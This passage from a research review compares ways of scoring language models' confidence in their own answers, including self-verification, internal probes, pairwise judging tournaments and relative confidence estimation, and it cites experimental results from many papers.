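| Qwen-7B | 0.555 → 0.886 | 0.166 → 0.239 | 0.593 → 0.667 | 0.123 → 0.351 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 → 0.765 | 0.119 → 0.272 | 0.611 → 0.548 | 0.075 → 0.307 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 → 0.759 | 0.134 → 0.064 | 0.590 → 0.608 | 0.109 → 0.073 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 → 0.525 | 0.080 → 0.538 | 0.562 → 0.363 | 0.040 → 0.591 |
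| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 → 0.463 | 0.383 → 0.339 | 0.614 → 0.494 | 0.399 → 0.340 |

On the science questions, Qwen-7B became far better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, but its probabilities became less well calibrated. Phi-2 improved on both measures, while DeepSeek's ranking got worse and its calibration improved slightly. So a change in either measure doesn't predict a change in the other.

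With a well-placed threshold on the new scores, Qwen-7B could answer 46% of the science questions with no more than one error in ten, compared with less than 1% using the first score. But as with the 0.95/0.90 judge, someone would first have to find that threshold by checking scores against known answers.

The first score is a weak opponent, though. Phalod also tried adding up the log-probabilities of the words in each option without averaging over length. With this method Qwen-7B reached an AUROC of 0.753 on the science questions and 0.742 on TruthfulQA, where it clearly beat P(True), and there was no need to ask a second question. (The method sometimes chooses a different answer, so the comparison isn't exact.)

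Self-verification was much less reliable on TruthfulQA, where TinyLlama's wrong answers usually outscored its right ones. Phalod suggests that self-verification may detect shaky reasoning but not a fluently repeated falsehood, though he adds that the two tests differ in too many ways to prove this. If the explanation is right, asking the model to check its answer can't help much, because the same misconception would produce both the answer and the judgement.

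### Knowledge that the answers don't show

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models contain more knowledge than appears in their outputs. They score each answer to a question separately, then define knowledge of the fact as how often the right answer scores higher across all pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Unlike AUROC over many questions, this measure compares only answers to the same question, so an offset shared by all of a question's answers can't affect it.

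Researchers tested three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on roughly 1,700 questions about who a person married, who made a product, which record label a musician was signed to, or who wrote a book. Each model produced 1,000 randomly sampled answers to each question, plus the one it would normally give. Another model marked these answers against the known answer. For 64% of questions, the known answer wasn't among the samples, so the researchers added it.

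The researchers then compared two kinds of score. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing an answer or P(True). The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on separate questions. The probe takes the model's internal activity while the model processes a question and an answer, and estimates whether the answer is right.

One of their examples asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores for six possible answers were:

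| Answer | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe scores every correct answer above every wrong one, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would reject all six. At the same threshold, P(True) would accept four, two of which are wrong. A threshold of 0.07 would let the probe classify all six correctly, but choosing it would require already knowing which answers were correct.

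Across all three models and all four kinds of question, the probe ranked more pairs correctly than any external score. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

It is debatable how much of this counts as the model's own knowledge. The probe was trained on labelled answers and the P(True) prompt was not, so part of the gap may come from training a good judge on top of the model. Still, the probe had no access to the test facts during training, so the information that let it rank those answers must have come from the model. A low P(True) therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Picking the answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy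 only modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. The same method would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had been added to the samples wherever it was missing. A perfect judge would have reached 44.3% from the original samples alone, so the probe often passed over a right answer that the model had produced.

### Using more than the top score

A simpler way to get more information from a judge is to use every possible score, weighted by its probability. A model asked to rate an answer from 1 to 5 gives each number a probability, but usually reports only the most likely one. This can hide a difference between two answers. In an example from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), two stories both get 5 as their most likely score, but their weighted averages are 3.84 and 3.31.

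Researchers compared the average score with the most likely score, using four judge models and pairs of responses for which people had already marked the better one. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The gains were especially large when models rated single answers to reasoning tasks. Accuracy on these rose from 80.3% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 64.8% to 81.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

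Most of the improvement comes from breaking ties. On a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied in 17% of pairs, and a tie counts as half right. The averages picked the better response in 72% of those pairs, which adds 0.17 × (72 − 50), or about 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained.

A finer scale can help with the same problem, but the benefit may depend on how the score is calculated. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026), a paper on how models place political parties, cites earlier evidence that a finer scale closes much of the gap between rating and comparing. Wang and colleagues found that a scale from 1 to 99 reduced GPT-4o's ties only when they used the probabilities of all the scores. When they used these probabilities to calculate an average score and rounded it to a whole number, ties fell from 16% to 3%. When they used only the most likely score, ties rose slightly.

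Writing out the reasoning first often lowered accuracy, because the judge then put nearly all its probability on one score. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with averages was 79.3% without written reasoning and 72.7% with it. These judges rated other models' responses and were tested against human preference, not truth, so the gains may differ in size for models checking their own facts. Discarding the probabilities should still lose information, though. If a model's P(True) is 0.9 for one answer and 0.6 for another, its most likely verdict is "true" for both.

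### Knowledge, threshold or readout?

A model can misjudge its own answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge, because its threshold for calling an answer true is too high or too low, or because the method of reading out its score loses information. How much each cause contributes varies between models and tasks, and some experiments isolate one cause better than others.

A model's threshold can be badly misplaced. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling 87 open conjectures in geometry and analysis. It gave itself at least a 50% chance on every one, and its estimates implied that it would settle about 54, but it settled nine. Its AUROC was still 0.714. It settled two of the 42 problems to which it had given less than a 60% chance, and three of the eight to which it had given between 80% and 90%. These were forecasts,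 not verdicts on finished answers, but they show that a model can rank usefully even when its calibration is very bad.

Models can be just as generous when they judge finished answers. A reasoning model in *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) gave high scores to almost everything before researchers trained it to judge. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) report that models often overrate plausible but wrong solutions when judging them in isolation.

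Overconfidence is sometimes easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that models with chatbot training were badly overconfident on multiple-choice questions. They largely fixed this on three tests by raising the temperature, a setting that makes probabilities less extreme, to 2.5. In a choice between two options, this turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%. It never changes which option comes first, so the models' rankings were already just as good before the correction.

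The way confidence is measured can matter just as much. On questions about data tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.812 for the confidence a Gemini model stated in words, but only 0.507 for its P(True), which is close to chance. Someone who measured only P(True) would have concluded that the model couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

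Missing knowledge is harder to measure, partly because AUROC over many questions can overstate how well a model judges its answers. Suppose a model gets nine out of ten answers right on an easy question and one out of ten on a hard one. If it scores every answer to the easy question at 0.9 and every answer to the hard one at 0.1, its AUROC is 0.90, though it can't distinguish any two answers to the same question. The offset here raises AUROC because it follows the difficulty of the questions, unlike the earlier offset, which lowered AUROC because it was unrelated to truth.

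Much of a model's apparent self-knowledge may be a sense of which problems are hard for everyone. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared the confidence of different models and found that they shared almost all of their calibration. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) calculates AUROC separately for each problem, so differences in difficulty between problems don't affect the score. On difficult maths and science problems, its twenty results for P(True) range from 0.44 to 0.72, and half of them are below 0.57.

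We can also separate random errors from consistent ones by having a model rate the same answers many times. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, did this with models rating their own solutions. If a wrong solution outscores a right one with probability p, they split the error into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias, and the second is the variance, which measures how much the order changes from one rating to the next. For p = 0.3, they are 0.09 and 0.21. Averaging many ratings removes the variance, so the solution with the higher average always wins. If that solution is the wrong one, the model makes the same mistake every time, and all of the remaining error is bias.

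When two open models rated solutions to maths, code and puzzle problems, averaging more ratings steadily reduced the variance, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. The researchers estimate that bias would eventually make up 91% to 99% of the error. The bias also levelled off for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, on computer tasks. Neither a better threshold nor more averaging can correct the errors caused by bias, because the model consistently rates the wrong solution higher.

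Some of this bias probably reflects missing knowledge, but a model may also systematically prefer a certain kind of answer. In a preliminary experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues had other models rank the same solutions in place of one of the open models, and found that this could reduce the bias.

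## How well models choose between their own answers

Models that rate their own answers one at a time often give high ratings to wrong ones. Singh and colleagues tested whether models choose better when they compare their answers in pairs. Their method, V1-Infer, works on existing models without further training, although they also trained a model to judge pairs. V1-Infer is most useful for tasks like programming, where a system can't pick the most common answer.

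### A tournament of four answers

V1-Infer first has a model answer the same question several times, usually 8 or 16. It then shows the model two of those answers side by side. The model writes out its reasoning and rates the correctness of each answer from 1 to 10, and the answer with the higher rating wins.

Clear wins count for more than narrow ones. The weight of a comparison is the gap between the two ratings divided by 9, the largest possible gap, so a 9–3 win has a weight of 0.67 and a 6–5 win only 0.11. A tie counts as half a win, with a weight of 0.1. An answer's score is the total weight of its wins divided by the total weight of all its comparisons, so it runs from 0 to 1.

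Comparing every pair would take a lot of computation. Eight answers make 28 pairs, while rating the eight separately takes only eight calls to the model, as *Mid-Harness* (2026), a paper on choosing actions for AI agents, notes. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, but V1-Infer uses only 16, 32 or 48 comparisons by choosing the pairs carefully. It starts with random pairs and makes sure that every answer is compared with at least two others. It then ranks the answers by score and spends the remaining comparisons on answers with similar scores, much as a Swiss-system chess tournament pairs players with similar results, because comparing the best answer with the worst again would probably add no new information.

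Suppose a model gives four answers to a maths problem, A, B, C and D, and only B is right. The table shows the ratings in each round and the scores afterwards.

| Round | Ratings | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 7, B 6; C 7, D 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | C 8, A 6; B 8, D 3 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | B 9, C 4; A 6, D 5 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

B loses to A by one point in the first round. In the second it beats D by five, which far outweighs the loss, so its score rises to 5/(5 + 1), or 0.83. (The division by 9 cancels out.) B and C now have the two highest scores and haven't been compared, so the third round pairs them. B wins by five and finishes on 10/11, or 0.91, while C falls to 5/10.

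If every win counted equally, A, B and C would tie on two wins each, because A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. The weights break the tie in favour of the right answer, but only because the model gave larger gaps when it was right. Weighting would worsen the results of a model that gave its largest gaps when it was wrong.

With only four answers, three rounds cover every pair, so there is no benefit to choosing which pairs to compare. The choice matters more with 16 answers. On LiveCodeBench-v6, a set of programming problems, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B solved 76.3% of the problems with 48 chosen comparisons and 72.5% with random ones.

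### Pairs against single ratings

Singh and colleagues compared V1-Infer with a pointwise judge. The same model rated each answer on its own, also from 1 to 10, and the system kept the highest-rated answer.

Comparing answers worked better than rating each one alone. With 16 answers per problem, GPT-OSS-20B's score rose from 66.1% to 73.3% on CodeContests, a set of 165 problems from programming competitions, or 12 more problems solved. The much smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 39.4% to 46.1%. On HMMT, a mathematics competition for school students, GPT-OSS-20B gained 10.0 points and Qwen gained 6.7, but the set has only 30 problems, so they solved just three and two more problems respectively.

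The researchers also tried SWE-bench Lite, which consists of 300 real bug reports and requests from Python projects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight possible fixes for each and then chose one. When choosing, it saw only the report and the proposed changes, not the rest of the code or any test results. It resolved 33.3% of the issues by comparing fixes and 28.3% by rating them separately. Always taking the first fix would have resolved 26.3%, only two percentage points less than rating them separately.

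V1-Infer can help only when a model's attempts include both right and wrong answers. On the easy LiveCodeBench problems, 99.3% of GPT-OSS-20B's attempts were already right. On the hard ones, a single attempt was right 40.2% of the time, and the answer V1-Infer chose was right 63.9% of the time.

The pairwise judge has an advantage in these comparisons because it can use up to 48 calls to judge 16 answers, while the pointwise judge uses only 16. Singh and colleagues therefore also tested each method with 64 calls in total, including those that produce the answers. The pointwise judge rated 32 answers once each, and the pairwise judge made 48 comparisons among 16 answers. They report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved about 33% of the programming problems with the pointwise judge and 45% with the pairwise one.

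Both methods used 64 calls but divided them differently. Each comparison produces two ratings, so the pairwise judge rated every answer six times on average. The pointwise method rated every answer once and used the remaining calls to produce more answers. More answers increase the chance that at least one is right, but also add wrong answers that might get a high rating. The pointwise method could have used its 64 calls to produce 16 answers and rate each three times, but Singh and colleagues didn't try this.

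### Twelve perfect scores

One LiveCodeBench problem asks for a program that matches groups with elements whose values divide the group sizes. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 16 programs, four of them correct. When it rated each program separately, it gave 12 of them a score of 10 out of 10, and nine of those 12 were wrong. One of the correct programs scored only 3.

Singh and colleagues call this score saturation, meaning that so many answers get the top rating that the ratings no longer separate them. Three of the 12 programs with a perfect score were correct. That is 25%, the same share as among all 16 programs, so picking at random from those 12 would have been no better than picking from the full set.

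The system broke ties by taking the first program in the list. That program was wrong because it checked every element for every group and ran out of time on large inputs. When the model compared programs, it chose a correct one that found the divisors of each group size and looked them up directly. Both programs give the same results on small examples, so a judge who only works through the examples in the problem would miss the difference.

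The tie-breaking rule can make pointwise judging look worse or better than it is. On another problem, 14 of the 16 programs were correct, and 15 got 10 out of 10. The one wrong program among those 15 was listed first, so the pointwise judge chose it. A random choice among the 15 would have been right 14 times out of 15. On a third problem, all 16 programs got 10 out of 10, and the only correct one happened to be first, so the pointwise judge chose correctly. The pairwise judge chose a wrong program that counted repeated numbers twice.

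Besides saturating, single ratings can put a wrong answer above a correct one. In one case, the only correct program of 16 got a rating of 8 and a wrong one got 10, so no tie-breaking rule could have helped. The comparisons still ranked the correct program first. Singh and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how much of the overall gain comes from breaking ties.

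Ratings cluster near the top of the scale on other tasks too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that models asked for a whole-number rating from 1 to 10 mostly gave 7, 8 or 9.

### Contrast or a finer scale?

Both judges rate answers on the same 1–10 scale, but the "pairwise" judge rates two answers at the same time. Singh and colleagues argue that, because the scale is the same, the difference between the judges isolates the effect of comparing. It doesn't fully isolate it, because the ratings are also used differently. V1-Infer combines several pairwise ratings into a score that can take many values between 0 and 1, while the pointwise score is a single whole number. Some of the gain could come from the finer final score, and some from averaging out random errors.

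The other possible source is the contrast effect, and one pair of fixes from SWE-bench looks like a clear example. Both add the same check to a Python program, but one doesn't indent the line that should depend on it, which is an error in Python. The pairwise judge chose the working version, while the pointwise judge chose the broken one. A missing indent is easier to notice when the two versions are side by side. But one example can't rule out a tie or a lucky rating.

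To separate the effect of contrast from that of the finer scale, researchers need to compare V1-Infer with a pointwise judge that also has a fine scale. The model would rate the same 16 answers one at a time, and the system would score each answer by its probability-weighted average rating, as Wang and colleagues did. If V1-Infer still chose better, that would be evidence for contrast, while equal performance would mean that seeing the answers together had added nothing. Both conditions should average the same number of ratings per answer, since averaging more ratings reduces noise by itself.

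This control wouldn't need special access to the model. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) measured the probability of "yes" when a model checks an answer to a maths problem. Between 68% and 96% of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, but they still took between 137 and 1,686 different values in each of six tests, so two answers that both look certain can have different scores. Commercial services typically reveal only the 20 or so most likely next words, and this limit changed AUROC by less than 0.0001.

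In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) always showed the judge two answers together and changed only how they read out and combined its scores. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the answers were records of AI agents attempting tasks in a computer terminal. Using the probabilities of 20 possible scores instead of only the most likely score raised the share of correct choices from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 repeated judgements instead of using one raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%. Because the judge always saw both answers, the contrast between them can't explain these gains.

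Kwok and colleagues also found that a judge using only its most likely score gave both answers the same score in 27% of pairs, so seeing two answers together doesn't prevent ties. V1-Infer probably overcomes this problem partly because it compares each answer with several others, and an answer is unlikely to tie with all of them.

The benefits of a finer scale and of repetition seem to overlap. Kwok and colleagues divided the average gap between right and wrong answers by its standard deviation. With 16 repetitions, this ratio rose only from 0.775 to 0.799 when they used 20 possible scores instead of one. An average of 16 whole-number ratings is already quite a fine scale, so there was little left to gain. For the same reason, a pointwise judge with repeated ratings might close some of the gap with V1-Infer even without using the probabilities.

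The order of the answers could have the opposite effect and hide some of the benefit of contrast. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, found that when two answers swap places, judges change their verdicts more often on harder tasks. One judge, CompassJudger-7B, gave the same verdict in both orders for only 69% of pairs from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions. V1-Infer has no step that shows each pair in both orders. Kwok and colleagues start their tournament with a round in which every answer appears once in first place and once in second. They report that this tournament chooses better than V1-Infer with fewer comparisons.

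### An earlier tournament

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had already compared a tournament with two ways of judging single answers. They used 21 models without chatbot training, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and then selected the best of them in different ways:

- In the tournament, the model compared answers in pairs and only the winners went on to the next round. After five rounds, 4 of the 128 answers were left.
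- With ratings, the model gave each answer a whole number from 1 to 10 after writing out its reasoning, and the researchers kept the answers with at least 8.
- With probabilities, the model judged each answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and they kept the 20% with the highest probability of "Correct". This is much the same as P(True).

The results were mixed. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the accuracy of four of the models.

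| Model | Accuracy of all answers | Ratings | Probabilities | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 74.6% | +2.5 | +4.8 | +6.4 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 61.0% | +3.6 | +7.5 | +7.8 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 53.2% | +1.8 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.7% | +2.7 | +6.8 | −0.4 |

The tournament beat the ratings for 14 of the 21 models but beat the probabilities for only seven. We would expect this if a coarse scale is a large part of the problem with single ratings. Every model's most common rating was 10, as in the V1 study, while the probabilities could still separate answers that the model considered correct.

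However, other differences between the methods could also have affected the results. The tournament kept about 3% of the answers and the probability method kept 20%, and keeping fewer answers usually improves a good judge's results. The ratings also came after written reasoning, unlike the probabilities. And the tournament was stricter than V1-Infer, because it eliminated an answer after one loss. In the example with four answers, it would have eliminated B in the first round.

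Later rounds of the tournament generally added less than earlier ones. Song and colleagues explain that the remaining wrong answers are increasingly ones that the judge mistakenly picks. If a model consistently picks a certain kind of wrong answer, such answers become more common among those remaining after every round. V1-Infer can't remove such a bias either, however many comparisons it makes.

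### Are models really better at relative judgements?

Search engines provide a larger test of the same question. Given a search query and a list of documents, a model can either score each document's relevance or put the whole list in order. Early studies found that ordering worked better, and many researchers concluded that models are better at relative judgements of relevance than absolute ones. But the absolute judgements in those studies were usually just "relevant" or "not relevant". Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Yes and No*, improved the rankings by adding labels for partial relevance.

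Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Likert or Not*, compared finer scales directly with ordering. GPT-4o scored documents from ten public datasets on scales of 2 to 11 points, and also sorted them by comparing several at a time. The measure, NDCG@10, is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results, and it is 1 for a perfect order. The table shows the results for three of the datasets and the average across all ten.

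| Method | Covid | SciFact | News | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-point scale | 0.776 | 0.706 | 0.429 | 0.527 |
| 3-point scale | 0.814 | 0.730 | 0.472 | 0.558 |
| 5-point scale | 0.820 | 0.744 | 0.479 | 0.568 |
| 7-point scale | 0.851 | 0.758 | 0.484 | 0.574 |
| 11-point scale | 0.849 | 0.753 | 0.487 | 0.571 |
| Ordering the list | 0.852 | 0.799 | 0.531 | 0.585 |

On average, the 11-point scale closed about three-quarters of the gap between the 2-point scale and ordering. Most of the improvement came from the first few extra points, and going from 7 points to 11 added nothing. Each rating was only the most likely score, so weighting the scores by their probabilities might have closed more of the gap.

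Godfrey and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. Ordering was significantly better than the 11-point scale in only 9 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, all of them from the SciFact, News and DBPedia datasets, so whether comparing helped depended more on the documents than on the model.

The results were different on two private datasets that Godfrey and colleagues built from documents on American tax law. The datasets have 334 queries, and experts added the relevance labels in May 2024, after the models' training data ended. Ordering was significantly better in almost every test, though only slightly better for GPT-4o and Claude. The public datasets may hide part of this advantage, because a model that remembers the right labels from its training will do well with either method. Comparison may also just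 help more with tax documents, and the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

The researchers also asked models to order the documents and score them at the same time. This improved AUROC in 10 of the 40 combinations and worsened it in at least 15. One possible reason is that a model given a list scores each document relative to the others, so a mediocre document among bad ones gets too high a score. Seeing alternatives can therefore improve the order of a list without improving the scores as absolute judgements.

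Godfrey and colleagues claim that the standard tests provide little support for the idea that models are better at relative judgements as a general rule, but not that they have refuted it. Their results are a strong reason not to attribute the whole gain in V1 to comparison. The results can't be used to estimate the size of the contrast effect in V1, because two documents can both be relevant to some degree, while two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right.

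### From programs to facts

Most of the evidence for V1-Infer comes from programming and mathematics, where a judge can work out which answer is right. For example, a model can follow two programs through a small test case and see where their results differ. Facts are often harder to check this way. If a model never learned who wrote a book, it can't work out the answer by comparing two possible authors.

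Song and colleagues found almost no benefit from self-verification on factual questions. They used 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with known answers, and kept the answers that the models gave the highest probability of "Correct". No model gained as much as one percentage point in accuracy, and accuracy often fell. The largest Qwen-2 model, for instance, started at 41.5% and gained 0.3 points.

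Song and colleagues measured the improvement within each question, so knowing which questions are easy doesn't help a model on this measure. Their result can therefore still be consistent with the finding of Kadavath and colleagues that answers with a high P(True) are right more often.

The study didn't run the tournament on these factual questions, so we don't know whether comparing answers would have helped. The later version of V1, which Singh and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds open-ended medical questions to the tasks on which comparing improved the choice. Medical answers are closer to factual claims than programs are, but one can also be better than another because it is more complete or easier to follow. A direct test would use mixed pairs of short factual answers and compare the pairwise choices with fine-grained scores for the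 same answers.

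## Comparing confidence across different questions

A system that answers many questions must identify which answers to withhold or pass to a person for checking. Choosing between two answers to the same question doesn't identify them, so Shrivastava and colleagues had models compare their confidence in answers to different questions, a method they call relative confidence estimation. The model first answers every question. The researchers then show it two of the questions with its own answers and ask, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" After many such choices, a program gives each answer a score, as if the questions were players in a tournament.

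Comparing answers to different questions loses most of the advantages of a mixed pair. A judge who sees "Canberra" next to "1453", the year Constantinople fell, can't use one answer to check the other, and both may be right. The two questions also have different offsets, so the offsets no longer cancel. But the judge still doesn't need a threshold or a steady numerical scale, and models often use such scales poorly. In earlier work, the same researchers found that GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 to half of its answers across 12 datasets.

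### Three questions, three matches

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" for the capital of Australia, "1453" for the fall of Constantinople, and "Bobo-Dioulasso" for the capital of Burkina Faso, which is wrong. Elo, the rating system used in chess, starts every question at 1000. Before each match, it calculates how likely the eventual winner was to win:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((loser's score − winner's score) / 400))

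The winner then gains 400 × (1 − P) points and the loser loses the same number, so a surprising result changes the scores more than an expected one.

| Match | P | Australia | Constantinople | Burkina Faso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Australia beats Burkina Faso | 0.50 | 1200 | 1000 | 800 |
| Constantinople beats Burkina Faso | 0.76 | 1200 | 1096 | 704 |
| Australia beats Constantinople | 0.65 | 1342 | 954 | 704 |

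Finally, the program rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Australia gets 1, Constantinople 0.39 and Burkina Faso 0.

The order of the matches affects these numbers. If Australia beats Constantinople first and Burkina Faso second, and Constantinople beats Burkina Faso last, the ranking is the same but Constantinople's rescaled score is 0.63.

The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem by fitting all the results at once. In this example, however, Australia never loses, so its best-fitting score is infinitely high. Shrivastava and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty for extreme scores. They also tried TrueSkill, a rating system for online games, which stores an estimate of each player's score and the uncertainty of that estimate. The uncertainty shrinks over more matches, so later results change a question's score less.

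### Withholding the least confident answers

The researchers tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 14 multiple-choice datasets, using 250 questions from each. The subjects included medicine, law, chemistry and common sense. Their main measure is a model's accuracy when it withholds its least confident answers, averaged over every possible number of withheld answers.

For example, suppose a model gives four answers and three are right. Ranked from most to least confident, the answers are right, right, wrong and right. The model's accuracy is 100% on the top answer, 100% on the top two, 67% on the top three and 75% on all four, for an average of 85%. If the wrong answer came last, the average would be 94%, and if it came first, 48%. Like AUROC, this measure depends only on the order of the scores.

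The study compared three methods. With direct scores, the model gave each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. With repeated sampling, it answered each question 15 times, giving a confidence each time, and a program combined the results. The third, the comparison method, also used up to 15 calls per question. The table shows the average over the 14 datasets, using the best of the three rating systems for each model.

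| Model | Accuracy measure: direct | Sampling | Comparing | AUROC: direct | Sampling | Comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 81.3% | 82.3% | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.7% | 81.1% | 81.9% | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 85.4% | 87.2% | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.4% | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

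Comparisons beat direct scores for every model, by 3.5 percentage points on average. The gain ranged from 6.1 points for Llama to 1.1 for Claude. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute Claude's small gain to its ability to give good absolute scores. This is probably only part of the reason, since GPT-4o gained 3.2 points even though its direct scores had a slightly higher AUROC than Claude's.

Comparing has a much less clear advantage over repeated sampling. The advantage averages 1.7 points on the accuracy measure, and Claude did very slightly better with sampling. By AUROC, sampling was better for three of the five models. Comparing has the higher average AUROC, but without Llama, sampling leads by about half a point. The accuracy measure also doesn't test only confidence here, because sampling can change which answer the model gives.

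The results also varied by subject. On college chemistry, Llama reached 58.5% with direct scores, 48.6% with sampling and 75.1% with comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, sampling was better, at 92.0% against 87.0%. GPT-4's direct scores beat its comparisons on TruthfulQA, 89.2% to 87.2%.

As with V1-Infer, some of the gain over direct scores may come from breaking ties, because the researchers randomly ordered answers that had the same direct score. Llama's lead over sampling grew from 2.2 to 4.9 points as the number of calls per question rose from 5 to 15. GPT-4o's lead grew from 0.9 to 1.8 points and stopped growing after 10 calls.

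### Confidence or difficulty?

GPT-4o's score fell slightly, from 87.2% to 86.8%, when it explained its choices in writing. Its explanations sometimes included invented evidence that made it confident in both answers.

Hiding the answers lowered GPT-4o's score more, from 87.2% to 81.9%. In this test, GPT-4o saw only the two questions and said which was more difficult. Seeing its answers therefore seems to help a model judge its confidence, although the prompt also changed from asking about confidence to asking about difficulty. Even so, 81.9% is only 2.1 points below the result for its direct scores, which it gave while seeing its answers.

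*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* found that models largely agree on which questions are hard. On factual questions, the 20 models it studied differed mainly in how readily they said they could answer. Asking a model to compare its confidence on two questions removes this difference in thresholds. But comparing can't give a model knowledge of its own strengths, and on questions where the models disagreed, their confidence had little to do with their performance.

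### Later experiments

The closest study to a replication had mixed results. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) tested GPT-4.1-mini with both single ratings and pairwise choices between questions. For pairs in which the model answered exactly one question correctly, the paper measured how often the model picked that question. The table shows the results before any extra training.

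| Questions | AUROC of single ratings | Right question chosen |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Choosing did better on four of the six sets and much worse on TruthfulQA, where it was slightly below chance. The comparison isn't exact. The model chose before writing its answers, which probably made choosing harder. But the researchers used only pairs in which the model's repeated answers agreed more often for one question than the other, which probably made choosing easier. They also didn't combine many choices into a score, as a tournament does.

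Steyvers and colleagues then trained the model on each task. Training on single ratings didn't reliably improve its choices, and training on choices didn't improve its ratings. They conclude that the model learns the two tasks as separate routines. Training on both tasks together improved both for GPT-4.1-mini, but for Llama 3.1 70B it led to worse choices than training on choices alone.

Comparing exam questions in pairs has also helped models judge how hard the questions are. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Raina and Gales of 658 reading-comprehension questions. In that study, pairwise choices by ChatGPT-3.5 had a correlation of 0.404 with the questions' difficulty, compared with 0.183 for absolute ratings.

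Direct scoring worked better than pairwise sorting in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), where the task was to decide which proposed matches between Reddit users were correct. At a threshold where 90% of accepted matches were right, direct scoring found 8.7% of the true matches and pairwise sorting found 3.6%. But GPT-5.2 gave the scores and the weaker GPT-5-mini did the sorting, so the result is weak evidence about which method is better with the same model.

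Some newer models give much better direct scores than the five in the original study, which leaves less room for comparisons to help. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that direct scores had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. Using agreement with three extra samples as the confidence score gave only 0.765 and 0.790, partly because the models repeated their mistakes. For four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers, all three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer. With so few errors, the exact figures are uncertain, and the questions were easier for these models than many in the 2025 study.

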